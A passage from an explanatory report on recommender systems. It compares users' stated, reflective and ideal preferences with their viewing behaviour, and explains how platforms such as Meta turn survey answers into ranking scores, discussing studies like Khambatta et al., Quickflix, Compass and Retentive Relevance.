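The second and third feeds both increase viewing from five items to eight, so a platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell them apart. One raises the value of a visit from 5 to 8, while the other cuts it to 2. With the last feed, a visit would last 14 items and have a net value of −4, so the person stops opening the app. If the platform raised p gradually, it would see visits get steadily longer until they reached ten items, where their net value to the person is zero, and then stop.

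People can spend longer on a platform and get less value from it even when they aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a cook wants to learn how to poach an egg and deliberately chooses each video, but the platform replaces a few excellent videos with a long series that explains the method slowly. If v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 0.9, the cook watches ten videos instead of five, but the net value falls from 5 to 2.

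A stronger impulse to continue is not always bad, because the features that make a video hard to stop watching may also make it more enjoyable. If a change to the original feed raises p to 0.2 and v to 2.5, viewing rises slightly to 5.25 items and the net value rises to 7.25. The model therefore does not support a general rule that platforms should make their feeds less compelling.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues can't show how often people watch more than is good for them, because the numbers in its examples can be chosen freely. Nor does it prove that behaviour is a worse guide than reflection, because Kleinberg and colleagues choose to count the deliberate side's preferences as the person's real ones. People who find their true preferences in their more emotional moments would reject that assumption. The model also assumes that people can judge what an average visit is worth to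 them. Someone who overestimates this will keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

One suggestion is that a platform could find out which kind of feed it has by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the items are probably valuable but hard to stop watching. The platform would need to compare visits by the same person, because people who are bored or unhappy may both stay longer and report less satisfaction.

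A platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the third feed in the table, the person wanted five items and viewed eight. Because people estimate their own use badly, the platform should take the amount viewed from its logs and use the survey only for the amount wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, since a person who avoids the app altogether has no unwanted viewing.

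### Which side of the gap to believe

When users' reports and behaviour differ, the behaviour can be misleading. Because people are predisposed to pay attention to threats, Robertson, del Rosario and colleagues (2023) propose in *Changing the incentive structure of social media may reduce online proxy failure* that platforms give more weight to the preferences users express. A click on an alarming headline may not mean that the user wants to see more like it.

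A mismatch between self-reports and behaviour can also mean that the self-reports are misleading. This is clearly the best explanation for time estimates, because the errors in the logs are far too small to account for a correlation of 0.38 between estimated and logged time. The case is weaker for content preferences. People probably overstate their interest in documentaries and understate their interest in gossip, but none of these studies measured by how much.

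A user's answer and their behaviour may both be accurate but concern different things. Maya sets up her profile according to what she wants the app to cover in general, but when she clicks on a crime story she is choosing from what is on the screen that evening, perhaps after a burglary in her street. This explanation fits the news app well, because clicks there depend on events and on which section people are using. It also fits the survey on viral content, whose questions were about the public rather than the person's own feed.

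Random error always adds to the gap, because a few clicks are a noisy sample of what someone likes to read. The match between a person's clicks in one period and their clicks in the next is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. If Maya's most-clicked categories in spring and summer had an overlap of only 0.4, an overlap of 0.23 between her clicks and her declared interests would look much better.

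Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test for impulse, a platform could add a short pause before each item opens for a random group of users. If their clicks move closer to their stated preferences, impulse probably causes part of the gap. To test for social desirability, researchers could randomly assign people to an interviewer or an anonymous form. If the anonymous answers are closer to behaviour, some people were trying to look good. To test whether the answers and clicks concern different things, researchers could replace a general question about crime news with "Do you want to read this story now?" and see whether the gap closes.

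A platform could also offer to hide a category that someone often clicks on but says they don't want. If they accept and still have the setting on a month later, their deliberate choice supports what they said. If they turn it off after two days, the result is harder to interpret, because they may never have meant what they said, or they may have meant it and given in to temptation. Asking them the following week whether they are glad to have the category back would help to distinguish the two.

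## Self-reports compared with reflective judgement

When people are asked whether they are glad to have crime news back in their feed, they have to judge their own desire to read it. A stated preference, such as wanting to read crime news, needn't involve that judgement, because people often say what they want without considering whether they approve of wanting it.

### What reflection adds to an answer

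In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting the craving for the drug to go away. He compared an addict who hates the craving with one who is content with it. Both take the drug, and both might say they want it.

Two people may open a celebrity story every morning and say truthfully that they wanted to read it. One regards it as a harmless treat, while the other wishes they didn't have the habit. A system that used only their clicks and stated preferences would treat them alike.

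Reflection sometimes supports an impulse over a stated preference. Someone may ask for less gossip because it seems like the right thing to say, then realise that gossip gives them something to talk about with their sister. In that case, their clicks on gossip were closer to what they endorse than their request was.

Considered preferences are the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. They can differ from second-order desires. For example, a person can fully approve of their desire to follow a health channel without knowing that its advice is wrong, but they wouldn't want to follow it if they knew. A platform can supply missing information or show a wider range of videos, but to account for limited self-control, it may have to ask people what they want when they aren't tempted.

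Some considered preferences may never show up in behaviour. As *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* points out, people may want public debate that supports democracy, but they can't express that wish with any single click.

### Ways of measuring endorsement

Nobody can observe what a person would choose under ideal conditions, so researchers use substitutes.

| Measure | What the person does | What it assumes |
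|---|---|---|
| Delayed rating | Rates an item hours or days later | The temptation has faded but the memory hasn't |
| Regret | Says whether they wish they had skipped it | They can judge what they would have done instead |
| Advance choice | Chooses now what to see later | They can foresee their later mood, and plan for what they really want |
| Ideal preference | Says how much they would ideally want an item | They understand "ideally" as intended, and report their own ideals |
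| Answer after deliberation | Learns or discusses more, then answers | The information is fair, and thinking improves the answer |

Even a rating given soon after viewing differs from a choice. Stanca, Gui and Gallucci argue that sensational television can attract attention automatically, so viewers may choose it without being any more satisfied. Waiting longer to ask for a rating gives the excitement time to fade, but someone who has forgotten a clip can only report their general opinion of clips like it.

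Questions about regret usually cover only what people watched, so viewers can't report regret about missing a documentary that the feed never showed them. A platform that tried only to reduce regret could end up with a feed of harmless, dull videos.

Deliberation can also make answers worse. The students who wrote down their reasons for liking posters were later less satisfied with the ones they took home. Telling viewers that a video is misleading probably helps more than asking them to think harder about it, because it gives them something new to consider.

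### Films for tonight and films for later

Advance choices have one advantage over the other measures because people have to act on them. Read et al. (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, compared choices made all at once with choices made one at a time. They predicted that people choosing several things in advance would pick more "virtues", which have a small drawback now and a benefit later, and fewer "vices", which are the reverse. Two experiments with real choices, one between highbrow and lowbrow films and the other between prize-draw and instant-win lottery tickets, confirmed this.

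According to an account of the film experiment quoted in The Washington Times (2010), people picked three films from 24, one to watch immediately, one two days later and one two days after that. Most picked *Schindler's List*, but most did not choose it for the first day.

Read et al. based their prediction on hyperbolic discounting, a theory of how the appeal of a reward falls with delay. In its simplest form:

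Present appeal = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a comedy gives 6 units of pleasure on the evening someone watches it, and a serious film gives 9 units of satisfaction the day after. For tonight, the comedy's appeal is 6 and the serious film's is 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, so the comedy is more appealing. For an evening four days away, the comedy's appeal is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and the serious film's is 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5, so the serious film is more appealing. When that evening arrives, the comedy is more appealing again. If appeal halved with each day of delay, the comedy would be more appealing both for tonight and for four days away.

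A taste for variety could explain part of the result. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, found that people who choose several things together pick more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who slightly prefers comedies might pick a comedy every time when choosing one film each evening, but include a serious film when choosing three at once. They would choose more highbrow films in advance without any conflict between impulse and reflection. But variety alone doesn't explain why people put off *Schindler's List*, since they could have watched it first and the comedies afterwards.

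Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary life. They studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, over four months in 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, could keep up to three discs for as long as they liked, and listed the films they wanted next. The lists showed what customers chose for later, and the order in which they returned discs roughly showed what they chose to watch first.

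Milkman and colleagues had 145 American volunteers rate how far each film in a sample was a "should" (long-term benefit) and a "want" (short-term pleasure). They used the ratings of 500 films to estimate scores for all 17,258 in the Quickflix library, based on features such as genre and age. The strongest "should" was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, and the strongest "want" was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

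Customers kept the worthier films a little longer. The model predicts that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half, or 17%, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of the pairs where the first was worthier, compared with 11.3% of the pairs where it was less worthy, so most reversals probably had some cause other than the difference in worthiness. The true effect may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so could not change the order.

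A customer may keep a documentary for weeks because they are seldom in the mood for one and want it at hand when they are, not because they are procrastinating. Milkman and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the pattern weakened as the same customers rented more films. In their view, customers noticed that they were putting off worthy films and learned to stop. But practice could also teach people to predict their moods and order documentaries at better times.

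They also asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had sometimes returned a worthy film after a tempting one. Given three explanations to choose from, 64.5% said the tempting film was more appealing when it was time to watch one, and 31.4% said they were saving the worthy one for the right mood. Like the shoppers with the stockings, these people may have picked the reason that sounded most plausible.

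The worthiness scores came from volunteers, so they may not match the renters' own views. For example, a renter who loves military history may enjoy *Kokoda Frontline* and find *Alien vs. Predator* a chore.

Even if people do favour immediate pleasure, the film studies can't show which choice they would endorse. Read et al. end by asking whether choosing in advance or one at a time comes closer to what people "really" want. To find out, researchers would need to ask customers afterwards whether they were glad they had watched the documentary or wished they had watched something lighter.

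### Recommending what people ideally want

Researchers can also ask people about their ideals and build recommendations on the answers. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, first asked 898 people about 52 social media posts linking to news articles. People rated how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each article, on 100-point scales. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later.

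The researchers trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from people's answers about reading or saving the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the same questions about the 42 articles. The system then recommended either the remaining article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one of the ten at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal groups for whom the two models picked different articles.

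| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

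Ratings used seven-point scales, and all the differences were statistically significant. People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but thought they had gained more from them. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random articles on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that platforms and users could both benefit from giving ideals more weight, but accept that neither approach is better in every respect.

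The experiment compares two kinds of self-report, because the "actual" model learned from what people said they actually wanted to read, not from their clicks. The researchers simulated recommendations for the 448 of the original 898 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The actual model's picks scored only 4.4 points higher than the ideal model's on actual preference, while the ideal model's picks scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference. A platform with years of click data might build a much stronger model of actual preferences, and switching to the ideal model could then cause greater losses in clicks and enjoyment.

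Khambatta and colleagues also selected the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. One article offered personal finance tips and another revealed a paternity scandal. The two models might agree far more often in a feed of recipes and football results.

The researchers told people they had to read something and offered them either the recommended article or a random one from a set of ten. The 40% and 52% are the shares who chose the recommendation, not ordinary click rates. Most people in the ideal group preferred the random draw. Everyone then read the recommended article anyway, which let the researchers collect ratings from people who would normally have skipped it.

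On a real platform, people who don't open an article gain nothing from reading it. For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose that a rating of 1 means no benefit and that the steps on the scale are equal. The benefit per recommendation is then:

Benefit per recommendation = share who open the article × (average rating − 1)

For feeling better off, this gives 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for ideal recommendations and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for actual ones, so the advantage almost disappears. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because the calculation ignores whatever people do instead of reading, which may be worth more than what they would have read. But a platform can't assume that the benefit people report in an experiment will persist if they click less.

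The word "ideally" is also ambiguous. Khambatta and colleagues use it to mean a preference that a person would like to have, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire, but a participant could take it to mean "if I had more time" or "if I were as well informed as my colleagues". A busy parent might ideally want to read long articles about foreign policy without wishing to be less interested in football.

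### Prompting reflection in the feed

An ideal that someone states once may soon be out of date, or they may forget to act on it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats reflective preferences as something people work out while using a feed. The paper describes a browser extension, also called Compass, for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user creates a preference, such as more science facts or fewer video games, and the extension asks in the feed whether certain videos fit it. It also suggests new preferences, for example after the user dislikes a video, and shows summaries of what they have been watching.

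Compass changes the feed as well. If too few recent videos match a preference, the extension searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more like them. It can also insert matching videos directly and remove unwanted ones before the user sees them.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days on 15 people, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used Compass and seven used a simpler version, in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again. Participants could complete up to five half-hour sessions.

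Compass users refined their preferences 11.50 times each on average, compared with 0.14 times for users of the simpler version, or 92 refinements in total compared with one. But 76 of the 92 came from marking a video as a good or bad example of a preference, which the simpler version does not seem to have offered. Without these, the totals are 16 and one. People answered prompts that appeared while they were watching, but tapping "yes" under a video may take less reflection than rewriting a preference.

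The feeds also differed. On average, 49.3% of the videos that Compass users watched matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% for users of the simpler version. Compass users spent 58.7% of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21.0% for the other group. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even with so few people. In 54 of the 56 possible pairs of one Compass user and one user of the simpler version, the Compass user spent a larger share of time on matching videos.

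However, software matched the videos to users' preferences. A language model expanded the name of each preference into a list of topics and wrote a description of each video. The software counted a match when the two texts were similar enough. Users didn't judge which videos they had wanted, so a video could match "comedy" without being funny, or "financial advice" despite being a scam.

Barua and colleagues checked this method against 408 judgements in which participants said whether a video was relevant to one of their preferences. The method had an F1 score of 0.675 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged videos that were relevant with the share of relevant videos that were flagged. If those two shares were equal, about a third of the flagged videos would have been irrelevant. The researchers also used these judgements to choose the cut-off for a match, so the method may do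 worse on new ones.

Compass used similar software to find and insert videos, which favours it in the comparison. If the software misclassifies advertisements as financial advice, Compass could add them to the feed and the evaluation could then count them as wanted.

The study also can't show that reflection improved the feeds. Compass ran an average of 21.5 background simulations per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and its feeds matched users' preferences well from the start instead of improving over the sessions. This suggests that automation accounts for much of the difference. Researchers could separate the effects of reflection and automation by giving one group only the prompts and another only the automatic changes.

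Compass users reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. Most of their preferences concerned particular topics, such as football or a favourite comedy, rather than how much they watched or whether they watched compulsively. Barua and colleagues describe their results as suggestive rather than definitive. A study of this size can show that people will use prompts in a feed and that software can change what appears there, but not whether most people would approve of the new feed a few months later.

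### Checking one self-report against another

All the measures of endorsement in the table except advance choices are self-reports. Using one to test another is somewhat circular, because the same bias can affect both. For example, someone who wants to seem serious may say that they would ideally read about pensions, and later say that doing so made them better off. The two answers may agree because the person wants to seem serious.

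As with repeated film ratings, a consistent bias doesn't lower the correlation between people's answers before reading an article and their answers a week later. If half the variance in the answers reflects how much the article benefits them, 30% reflects a bias in favour of serious subjects and 20% is random error, the two sets of answers will correlate at 0.80.

The results from Khambatta and colleagues give some reason to worry that self-reports reflect general beliefs more than the experience of reading. Before reading the recommended article, people in the ideal group expected a benefit 0.69 points higher than people in the actual group did (4.06 against 3.37). After reading, the gap was 0.71 points. People may have predicted the benefit accurately from the post. Or they may have applied a general belief that finance tips are good for people and gossip isn't, both before and after, in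 which case reading the article added little to their judgement. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had not read the description of a messy crib predicted almost the same effect that readers reported.

Researchers could test this by asking a separate group to guess, from the post alone, how much better off readers of each article would feel. If the guesses matched individual readers' ratings, not just the average, the ratings would probably reflect beliefs about the subject more than the effect of reading.

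Later outcomes can also help. A researcher could ask someone a month later whether they had opened the savings account that an article recommended, or wait until the person knows how a piece of advice turned out, as researchers have done with chatbots. But many videos have no practical result to check. If someone watches a comedian for ten minutes, their opinion of the video may be the best evidence available.

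As another check, a platform could let people try two feeds for a week each, then choose one to keep for a month. This takes more effort than answering a survey, so people have less reason to choose a feed just to look good. Judgement is also needed, because someone might keep the more tempting feed and still wish they hadn't.

### Whether the later judgement should count for more

People who look back on an evening of watching videos know more than they did at the start, including what the videos were like and what time they got to bed. They also no longer feel the pull of the next clip. They can judge the evening as a whole, whereas each decision to keep watching concerned only one more video. Someone who regrets the same habit every morning for a year has good reason to want a different feed.

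The Quickflix data offer some support for this view. As customers gained experience, they put off watching worthy films less but kept ordering them. If this was learning, people brought their viewing closer to their plans instead of abandoning the plans, which is evidence that they endorsed the plans. The evidence is modest because the effects were small and other explanations remain.

But people can judge an earlier choice unfairly in hindsight. A football fan may regret staying up for a match because their team lost, even though the decision was reasonable before anyone knew the score. People can also forget what made an evening worthwhile. Someone who enjoyed an hour of funny clips may call it wasted time the next day because they can't remember any of them.

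Advance choices and stated ideals have a different weakness, because people give up very little when they make them. On Sunday afternoon, someone can put a three-hour documentary on their list for Thursday without being tired or having just put two children to bed. On Thursday they know more about what they need, so choosing a comedy may be a sensible decision rather than a failure of self-control. Their ideals may also come partly from other people, and someone who feels they ought to like documentaries may never have asked themselves why.

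Questions about benefit may undervalue leisure. "Did this make you better off?" suggests a lasting improvement, such as learning how to save money, and many people would hesitate to say yes about a funny dog video. Khambatta and colleagues found that people enjoyed the actual-preference articles half a point more. Treating the ideal recommendations as better means deciding that this enjoyment matters less. Some people put work before pleasure too consistently and, on reflection, would want a feed that encouraged them to relax.

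Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's deliberate preferences are the real ones, but a platform can check this by asking the same person at different times. If a viewer asks on Sunday afternoon for less gossip and still wants less late on Thursday night, while a gossip video is on the screen, the platform has good reason to act on the request. If the viewer wants less gossip only on Sundays, the platform could offer to hide it at the weekend and leave it in the feed on weekday evenings.

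## How survey answers become a ranking score

Platforms can't ask every viewer about every video. The ranking system also has to score a video before the viewer sees it, and the viewer can only answer a survey about it afterwards. Platforms therefore collect a small number of answers, train a model to predict what people would say about other videos, and rank by the predictions. This means that almost every "self-report" in a ranking formula is a model's estimate of how a viewer would answer.

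Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that predicting survey answers sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting clicks. Getting survey answers that are worth predicting is harder.

Suppose Rosa watches half of a video about restoring a bicycle. She then sees a survey question about how well the video matches her interests and taps four out of five. Her answer has to go through several steps before it can affect anyone's feed.

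### Choosing which views to survey

Platforms usually sample impressions, meaning single occasions on which a person sees an item. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta did this in the video feed of a large, unnamed social media platform. Their survey appeared at random anywhere in the feed, whether the person had watched, liked or skipped the video. A survey that followed only finished videos would have missed everyone who gave up. The question came straight after the video, so people had little time to forget it, and included a thumbnail they could replay.

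If a platform chooses impressions to survey at random, someone who watches 200 videos a day will get about twenty times as many surveys as someone who watches ten. The average answer will therefore mostly reflect the opinions of heavy users. Bakhshi and colleagues sampled active and less active users separately, which helps prevent this.

Like questions about regret, these surveys can't cover videos the feed never shows. If the feed had never shown Rosa any bicycle videos, her survey answers couldn't have covered them.

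### Choosing the question

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with five possible answers. They collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Name | What people answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worth Your Time | Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 |
| Interest Matching | How far does it match your interests? | 58,872 |
| Retentive Relevance | How likely are you to come back for more posts like it? | 63,708 |

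The researchers' own question, Retentive Relevance, asks people to forecast their behaviour. Before using it, the researchers had eight people think aloud while answering. Seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions, which suggests that people understand it but not that their forecasts are accurate.

The researchers averaged each person's answers within each type of content, such as fashion, and then correlated the averages. Answers about coming back had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests. Single answers would probably correlate less strongly, because averaging removes some random error.

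The relationship also depended on the subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, the intention to return followed "worth your time" more closely (0.69) than interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it followed interests more closely (0.65 against 0.51). A viewer may well plan to return for celebrity news without thinking it worth their time, so platforms that rank by different survey questions will promote different videos.

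Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Platforms had also tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. A company that chooses questions this way will tend to find that users agree with its existing measures.

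### Correcting for who answers

The usual correction for nonresponse bias is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply:

Weighted average = Σ (answer ÷ p) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ p)

Here p is the estimated probability that a person of this kind answers, and the sums cover everyone who answered. If one in a hundred people like Rosa answers, her answer has a weight of 100.

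The following invented example shows 10,000 surveys to two groups of viewers.

| | Daily viewers | Occasional viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share who answer | 10% | 1% |
| Answers received | 200 | 80 |
| Answers saying the video was a match | 120 | 24 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 100 |

The simple average is 144 matches out of 280 videos, or 51%. The weighted average is (120 × 10 + 24 × 100) ÷ (200 × 10 + 80 × 100) = 36%. If the people who answered are typical of their groups, 36% is the better estimate, because occasional viewers received most of the surveys and liked a smaller share of the videos.

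Weighting makes the estimate noisier because the result now depends heavily on 80 occasional viewers. The 280 answers are only about as informative as 122 equally weighted ones. Researchers often trim extreme weights to reduce this noise, but trimming brings back some of the bias. If the platform capped the weights at 50, its estimate would rise from 36% to 40%.

Bakhshi and colleagues estimated p from people's age group, region, time on the platform and recent activity. They chose the estimates to satisfy this condition for each characteristic:

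Σ (Z − p) × characteristic = 0

Z is 1 if a person answered and 0 if they didn't. The condition means that the expected number of answers from people with a given characteristic, such as being under 25, equals the number the platform received. After weighting, the differences on these characteristics were all below a tenth of a standard deviation.

The correction can fail when people's opinion of a video affects whether they answer, because none of these characteristics measures that opinion. Suppose half of the 8,000 videos shown to occasional viewers were a match, but irritated viewers were more likely to answer. If 0.6% of viewers with a match answer (24 people) and 1.4% of the others do (56 people), the platform receives the same 80 answers as before. The true share of matches is now 52%, but the weighted average is still 36%, and the simple average of 51% happens to be much closer.

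The platform can't detect this problem from the answers alone, but it could make the survey more prominent for a random group of users so that more of them reply. If that group's weighted average differs from other users', people who usually ignore the survey probably have different opinions from similar people who answer it.

### Training a model to predict the rest

Rosa's four out of five becomes a "yes" when Meta converts the five-point answers on Facebook Reels into two categories. This simplifies the modelling and reduces the noise in the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two options as positive and the bottom two as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at telling positive from negative.

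Sorting survey answers into two categories loses information. The model can't learn to prefer a video that people rate five to one they rate four, even though workshop participants said most answers are fours and fives. If neutral answers are left out of training, the model still has to score videos that many people would feel neutral about.

There are too few survey answers to train a large model from scratch. If engineers added them to the training data for Meta's main model, the far more numerous records of likes and watch time would outweigh them. For Reels, Meta instead trained a small extra layer that combines the main model's predictions to match the survey answers as closely as possible.

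Bakhshi and colleagues used a logistic regression, a simple model of the same general kind:

Total = baseline + Σ (weight × input)

P(positive answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The second formula turns any total into a probability. Suppose training produces a baseline of −0.5 and weights of 4 for the predicted chance of a like and −2 for the predicted chance of a skip. A video that Rosa has a 40% chance of liking and a 10% chance of skipping has a total of −0.5 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the model predicts a 71% chance of a positive answer. For a video with a 10% chance of a like and a 30% chance of a skip, the total is −0.7 and the prediction is 33%.

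The first formula closely resembles the one X uses to rank posts, since both multiply predicted actions by weights. But the weights in a survey model come from people's answers. If viewers often share videos and then say those videos don't match their interests, training will give sharing a low weight. Survey models of this kind are therefore largely a way of interpreting behaviour.

Predicting survey answers from viewing behaviour limits what the surveys can add to a ranking score. Suppose two viewers have similar histories and both watch a clip of shouting councillors to the end, but only one is glad to have seen it. Their survey answers would differ, but the model would predict nearly the same answer for both because its inputs are nearly the same.

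Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, and they present this as a strength of the survey. This suggests that the answers contain new information, although random error in single answers would also produce this result. But answers that are less related to engagement are harder to predict from it. The model also receives information about the video itself, such as its topic, which may help it predict some of what it can't predict from engagement.

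### How well the predictions match real answers

Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that one platform's predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, though better results were possible in some cases. Random error in the answers explains only part of this low correlation. Even if noise made up 45% of the variance in the answers, the predictions' correlation with people's true opinions would be only about 0.27.

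If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that the video with the higher prediction gets the higher answer in about 56% of pairs, only slightly better than chance. But a feed chooses from many candidates, and the videos in the top tenth of predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. A weak predictor can therefore still improve a feed, although it will often be wrong about individual videos.

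In newer figures for Reels, Meta compared its model with the older rules it had used to guess people's interests. Accuracy, the share of all videos that a method classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers agreed with, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were a match, according to the viewers. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

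| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Non-matches correctly identified | 416 | 456 |

Someone who assumed that no video was a match would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules. The survey model is clearly better, but it still misses a third of the videos that people consider a match.

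These counts also imply a correlation between predictions and answers of about 0.14 for the older rules and 0.41 for the survey model. The survey model's correlation is about twice the workshop figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. Meta's is based on yes-or-no answers to a single question, and the workshop figure was typical of other models on a platform that Cunningham and colleagues do not name.

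An average can also hide large differences in a model's performance. Several platforms told the workshop that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics, and for different users. The platforms might need to collect more answers where the predictions are poor.

### Adding the prediction to the score

Bakhshi and colleagues add the prediction to the existing ranking score only when it is fairly high or fairly low. If the predicted probability of a positive answer is p, the rule is:

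- If p is above 0.76, add α to the score.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Engineers can adjust α and β to change how much the survey affects the ranking score. The following example sets α to 0.05 and β to 0.5.

| Video | Existing score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors shouting | 0.76 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.67 |
| Recipe | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.73 |
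| Bicycle restoration | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.75 |

The bicycle video moves from last place to first. Much smaller values of α and β would have left the order unchanged, so if we know only that a platform uses surveys, we can infer little about how much the answers affect what people see.

The researchers chose the two cut-offs by checking predictions against real answers. About 80% of the videos above 0.76 had received a positive answer, and about 60% of those below 0.38 had received a negative one. Setting neutral answers aside, about two in five demotions would push down a video the person would have called a reason to return. The rule limits this harm because a video just below the cut-off loses very little.

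On Reels, Meta's survey model contributes to the final score and helps decide which videos become candidates. Meta trains some of its candidate-finding systems to imitate the survey model's predictions. Because these systems learn from predicted answers rather than people's actual answers, they may copy the survey model's errors.

### Whether people return when they say they will

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether survey answers could improve a forecast of who would return the next day. They counted someone as returning if that person watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The basic forecast used 28 days of each person's history, their activity that day and information about the video. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

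AUC in the table is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to someone who returned than to someone who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
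| Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |
| Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |

Only the question about coming back made a significant difference. A single answer added a striking amount to a month of behaviour data, but the question has an advantage because it is about almost the same thing the model forecasts.

The answer may also depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. A person's history already accounts for some of this, but less so when they have little history. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. To rank videos, a platform needs to know which ones bring people back. Comparing several answers from the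 same person would help to separate a video's effect from that person's habits.

### The 14-day test

Bakhshi and colleagues then added the predictions to the ranking of a live feed and compared results over 14 days.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Visits (sessions) per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | ±0.039 |
| How often people liked a video | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
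| How often people skipped a video | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Content that people reported | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| Signs of negative feedback | −1.527 | ±0.095 |
| Taps on "not interested" | −2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | ±0.075 |

The paper labels these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages are more plausible, since the number of sessions per user is a count. If they are percentages, people opened the app about three more times for every 10,000 visits. Within the margin of error, that increase could be anywhere from less than one extra visit to about six.

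Complaints fell by a much larger percentage than visits rose, but complaints are rare. If viewers give negative feedback on one video in a thousand, a 1.5% drop means about 15 fewer complaints per million views.

If the survey answers reflected only people's loyalty to the app, ranking by them should have changed very little, so the predictions must contain some information about the videos. Some of this information may come from the model's inputs rather than the survey. Those inputs include signs of negative feedback, and a platform could also reduce complaints by giving these signs more weight in its existing formula. A fairer test would compare the survey model with a ranking that uses the same inputs without any survey answers.

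The results for Reels look larger. In tests on more than 10 million users, Meta reports 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones, 5.2% more total engagement and 0.34% fewer violations of its content rules. Engineers had trained the model to predict answers to this kind of survey, so better ratings show that it worked as intended. They are weaker evidence that people were better off, because an optimisation target can improve without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure.

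*USM* (2024) describes another survey model, which its developers used to limit unpleasant experiences. After launch, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the rate at which people called content inappropriate in surveys fell by 2.06%. These results are similar to the fall in complaints in the 14-day test and suggest that survey models are fairly good at finding videos people object to.

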